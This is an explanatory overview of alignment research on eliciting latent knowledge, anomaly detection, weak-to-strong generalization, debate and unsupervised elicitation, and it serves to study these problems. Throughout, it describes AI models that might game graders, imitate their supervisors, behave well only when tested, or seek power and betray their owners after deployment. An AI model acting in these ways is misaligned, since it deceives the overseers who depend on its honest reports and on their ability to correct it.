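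Even a perfect reward would leave inner alignment unsolved, because Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey might score well throughout training and then seek power once deployed. ARC hoped that a solution to ELK would help with inner alignment too, since both problems require training to favor an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss. But ARC had very little idea how hard ELK would be for a model that trains further models as part of its thinking, because those further models could have latent knowledge of their own.

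### From ELK to anomaly detection

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem within a year. The other authors had different views.

By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on one approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how it would work. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, for why it predicts these images. When it predicts a diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames of video, the footage looks the same, but the image is now stable because the robber copied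 the diamond rather than because the diamond stayed where it was.

To allow for a little undetected tampering in the training data, ARC proposed leaving out some of the reasons the diamond appears safe and checking whether the rest still explain nearly all of the data. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tried to steal it (99.94% of cases), because a clever defense stopped a robber (0.05%), or because of tampering (0.01%). If up to 0.1% of cases can go unexplained, the absence of a robber is enough to explain the training data by itself. It doesn't explain a new case of tampering, so the method flags that case. A new case with no robber passes, because the other reasons can't explain enough of the training data without that one.

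But an AI that protected the diamond in a new and better way would also raise an alarm, just as if it had tampered with the camera. ARC hoped to fix this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, but a robber has to fake each of them. This approach needed a precise definition of an explanation, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one. ARC also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

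*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors using the models' internal features worked well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them.

The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC drew attention to his posts on its blog. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He also worried about missed betrayals, because an AI that behaves well in training to gain power, and later betrays its owner to gain power, arguably acts for the same reason both times. Some behavior also has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. If researchers accept that as a brute fact, they need a principled reason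 not to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one too.

Christiano answered this last objection in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything about the model's computation. It takes only facts about the outside data as given, and prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. This gives a reason to treat the two claims differently, but it doesn't show how to tell a clever defense from a clever theft.

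### Predicting behavior without testing it

ARC meanwhile changed its immediate goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) described a simple way to make an AI safer, which is to build a detector for catastrophic outputs and train the AI until the detector rarely fires. It is hard to measure how often the detector fires when the rate is very low. If an AI causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore set out to estimate a network's behavior from its internal structure more accurately than random testing could with the same amount of computation.

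The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by researcher Michael Winer, illustrates the difference with numbers below 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 have an even number of prime factors. Random sampling gives an estimate of 53% for the full billion. ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument that the share should be about half and corrects it only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so it barely moves from 50%. It never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen, which is the assumption an AI would exploit by behaving well only when tested.

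Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reported that the method beats sampling for simple neural networks with many units per layer and random weights. It estimates a network's average output without running the network. Hilton compared this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expected trained networks to be much harder. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

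Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Winer couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Others have moved away from such goals. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks toward research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

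ARC's current plan still needs a goal for the AI, and Winer favors a local version of indirect normativity much like the one from 2021. The AI would keep its user safe and leave hard questions to the user's future self. It would also have to make the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, without influencing that judgment. Winer called this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expected that nobody could test methods for it for years.

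## Does honesty carry over from questions people can check to questions they cannot?

ARC's worst-case standard rules out any training method that could fail, but it leaves open how often a model trained on questions people can check would answer other questions honestly. Christiano discussed this question in two posts in 2021, some months before the ELK report.

### Christiano's French experiment

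*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to make money for its owner and also to answer questions like "why did Alice just wire $1000 into my bank account?" The trainers use only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano hoped the AI would learn the intended policy, which is to answer as honestly as it can. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, it would tell its owner about the merger. He feared it would instead learn the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer scores well in training. An AI with this policy is honest only as long as honesty scores well. The human simulator is one example, but an AI with the instrumental policy would game any scoring rule, not just one that rewards matching a person's answers.

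After seven years of talking with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment were counting on the intended policy. They expected to find some way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers were very skeptical of this whole approach. Christiano had avoided it because he feared the instrumental policy, but he wanted to find the simplest case where the approach fails before concluding that the problem is hard.

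His second post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), proposes a test. A language model like GPT-3 learns to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. It must learn something about the tone of French sentences, because tone helps it predict the next word. Researchers would train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words, and then ask it about tone. Bilingual speakers can check its answers about tone, which nobody could do in the situation that worried Christiano.

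| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Only tested |

Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without the middle row. Even someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. If people penalize answers like that, the model must either tell the truth about tone or bluff convincingly. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything may be easiest to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

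His biggest concern was that a success might not mean much, because honesty would be easier to learn for French than for facts no human knows. Honest answers to questions about French closely resemble text the model saw in pretraining, its initial training, while convincing bluffs do not. A better test might use an AI that plays the video game StarCraft and explains what is happening, without having read anything about the game.

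Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy yet. If they generalized badly, the cause would probably be a more ordinary problem that researchers could study right away. If they generalized well, the instrumental policy would be the main remaining reason for pessimism.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments

The first large experiment of this kind was OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), which used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it labeled incorrectly. They then trained a larger model on those labels. To estimate the best the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million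 times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, the large model trained on its labels answers 72% correctly, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. Training on the small model's labels then recovers 12 of the 20 percentage points between the small model and the best result, so the PGR is 60%. A large model that copied all the small model's answers, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

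| Task | Training on weak labels alone | With an additional method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the widest gap, up from about 25%, with a confidence loss |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels up in steps |
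| Which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the text of the replies |

The auxiliary confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor's label disagrees. This makes the model less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes. It helped most when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, and slightly hurt performance when the two were close in ability. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short summary of the work, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language questions. The method did not work for predicting which replies people prefer, the task that matters most for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

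Burns and colleagues also tested a setup closer to ARC's training set, which has perfect labels but only easy cases. They trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on hard ones they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

### Why a high score is not proof of honesty

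Burns and colleagues named two important ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily learn to imitate a human supervisor. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating a much smaller model, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than the smaller students did. The researchers pointed out that a model that imitates its supervisor in this way is what ARC calls a human simulator.

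They tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's label to each language question, for example "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. No human supervisor would include their answer in the question, but a model that can predict the answer is in almost the same position as one that is shown it.

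Another experiment compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student was much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but barely improved on them when it could reproduce the mistakes exactly. This is a problem for human supervision, because people tend to make predictable mistakes.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data probably included many of the test questions in some form, along with people's answers. This is close to Christiano's worry about French. An AI's superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in any text, which may make it harder to elicit.

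Burns and colleagues tested whether leakage explains weak-to-strong generalization by using image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older model that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. AlexNet's labels therefore closed about 41% of the gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels, so leakage can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. But people can recognize the objects in these pictures, so the experiment doesn't involve knowledge that people can't check.

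A more basic problem with treating PGR as a measure of honesty is that researchers need to know the right answers to calculate it. Suppose the small model gets a science question wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. GPT-4 may be reporting what it believes, or it may be predicting what a well-informed person would say. Either way, it gives the same answer and raises the PGR. The two differ only where well-informed people are mistaken, and the researchers' answer key would probably be mistaken there too. A model could therefore reach a PGR of 100% by simulating an expert, much like the thorough observer in the SmartVault, instead of its weak supervisor.

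The results are evidence against the simplest pessimistic prediction, that a strong model trained on flawed labels will just learn the flaws. How far this applies to human supervisors depends on how easily the model can predict them.

### Combining the two approaches

Weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight deal with bad labels in different ways. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* explains that oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong training tries to get more out of a supervisor who is still weak.

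Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, suggested several ways to use both methods in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). For example, people could judge a set of debates, and a strong model could learn to extend their judgments to new debates. Developers could also train an AI with human oversight and AI assistance, then use a separate model trained by weak-to-strong methods to check it. Or they could use weak-to-strong training only for tasks where oversight doesn't work.

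Leike disliked relying on generalization alone, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when people could no longer check its answers, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He hoped that many consistency checks would make lying too difficult. The model's answers would have to agree with its critiques of its own work, with its answers to the same question asked differently, and with what researchers can see of its internal workings. A model that passed every check would be either honest or "an incredibly consistent liar". But a good human simulator could easily pass many of the checks on its answers, since what people believe is often consistent even when it is wrong. Checks on its internal workings would be harder to pass.

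Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had strong models debate each question and trained a weak model to label the questions with the debate as context. Using several weak models together made the labels more reliable. Combining debate with weak-to-strong training improved results on OpenAI's language questions.

In other debate experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that where debate improved judges' labels, it mainly reduced how often they accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is valuable in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

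In the experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that the model fooled an even weaker judge very quickly when there was no critic, but not in debate. Even when they prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way, training made it more accurate, and more so with debate than without.

### Drawing on what the model already knows

If a strong model already has the knowledge to answer, the labels may only need to show what kind of answer people want. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) proved that this can work under certain assumptions. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different ways of speaking, and the weak model as an unreliable example of one of them.

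In one of their examples, a weak model answers questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne, but the right answer is Paul Newman. Training a strong model directly on such answers can teach it the mistakes along with the style. The theorem implies that the strong model's average squared error is at least

(b<sub>w</sub>² + η²b<sub>s</sub>²) / (1 + η)²,

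where b<sub>w</sub>² is the squared bias of the weak labels, b<sub>s</sub>² is that of the original strong model, and η is how strongly training holds the model to its original answers. If both squared biases are 0.04, the bound is never below 0.02, whatever the value of η. More data doesn't help, because the model is blending two sources that are both wrong.

Somerstep and his co-authors therefore showed the strong model a few of the weak model's answers and had it write a new answer to each question. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style and named Paul Newman. They then trained the strong model on these refined answers.

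The proof assumes that the strong model contains the right concept and that the weak model's mistakes don't correspond to any of the strong model's other concepts. The second assumption fails in ELK because a strong model probably has a concept of what people believe, and human mistakes correspond to that concept. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also found, within the same framework, that refined answers are still somewhat biased. Another procedure would converge on the right answers with enough data, but researchers still need a version practical for language models.

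Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, the other labeled examples) − I(D),

where P is the probability the model gives to label y<sub>i</sub> for example x<sub>i</sub>, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the search could simply give every example the same label. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has found.

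For judging mathematics solutions and spotting common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment several times, and one of them replicated it with separate code. They also used the method to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as an assistant. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and coding.

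In their most interesting test for ELK, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. A model that simulated those people would not have reached 80%, so this is better evidence than a test on which people do well. But bloggers often mention their gender, so the model had probably seen many examples in pretraining of how men's and women's posts differ.

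The method can only find concepts that come naturally to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. ELK raises the opposite difficulty, since "true" and "what people believe" may both come naturally to the model, and both give consistent labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and several other methods also work by making a model's answers more coherent with each other, so the same difficulty may affect them.

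*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only for easy questions, mostly on Llama 3.1 models. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two mathematics solutions, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. In another test, nearly every method meant to separate true political statements from false ones was better at separating them by political leaning.

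One result was more encouraging. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a large Llama model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a smaller model, the figure was 67%. So what the classifier learned from very easy questions did carry over to a quite different task, but not reliably.

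Combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss. They warned that developers might not notice a failure on real tasks, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers to check against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. In deployment, developers would ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This might elicit knowledge that no real evaluator could check, but the model might instead report its guess about what a very careful person would conclude. ARC's early proposals failed because they could produce this same kind of bad reporter.

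### Learning what the grader wants

Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make language models more convincing to people but no more accurate. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect with an AI judge when there was no critic.

These results are real cases of the pressure Christiano described in 2021. The reward depended on what the grader believed, so a model could earn it by being right or by being persuasive. But these models were graded on their ordinary answers, so the results don't show that a reporter trained to answer questions from a model's internal state would lie.

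In 2021, Christiano had not expected the instrumental policy to appear in the models of the time. He returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, having recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He also said that models can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants, as *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported.

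In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he said that fixing such problems and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hoped AIs would work out a solution as they became more capable.
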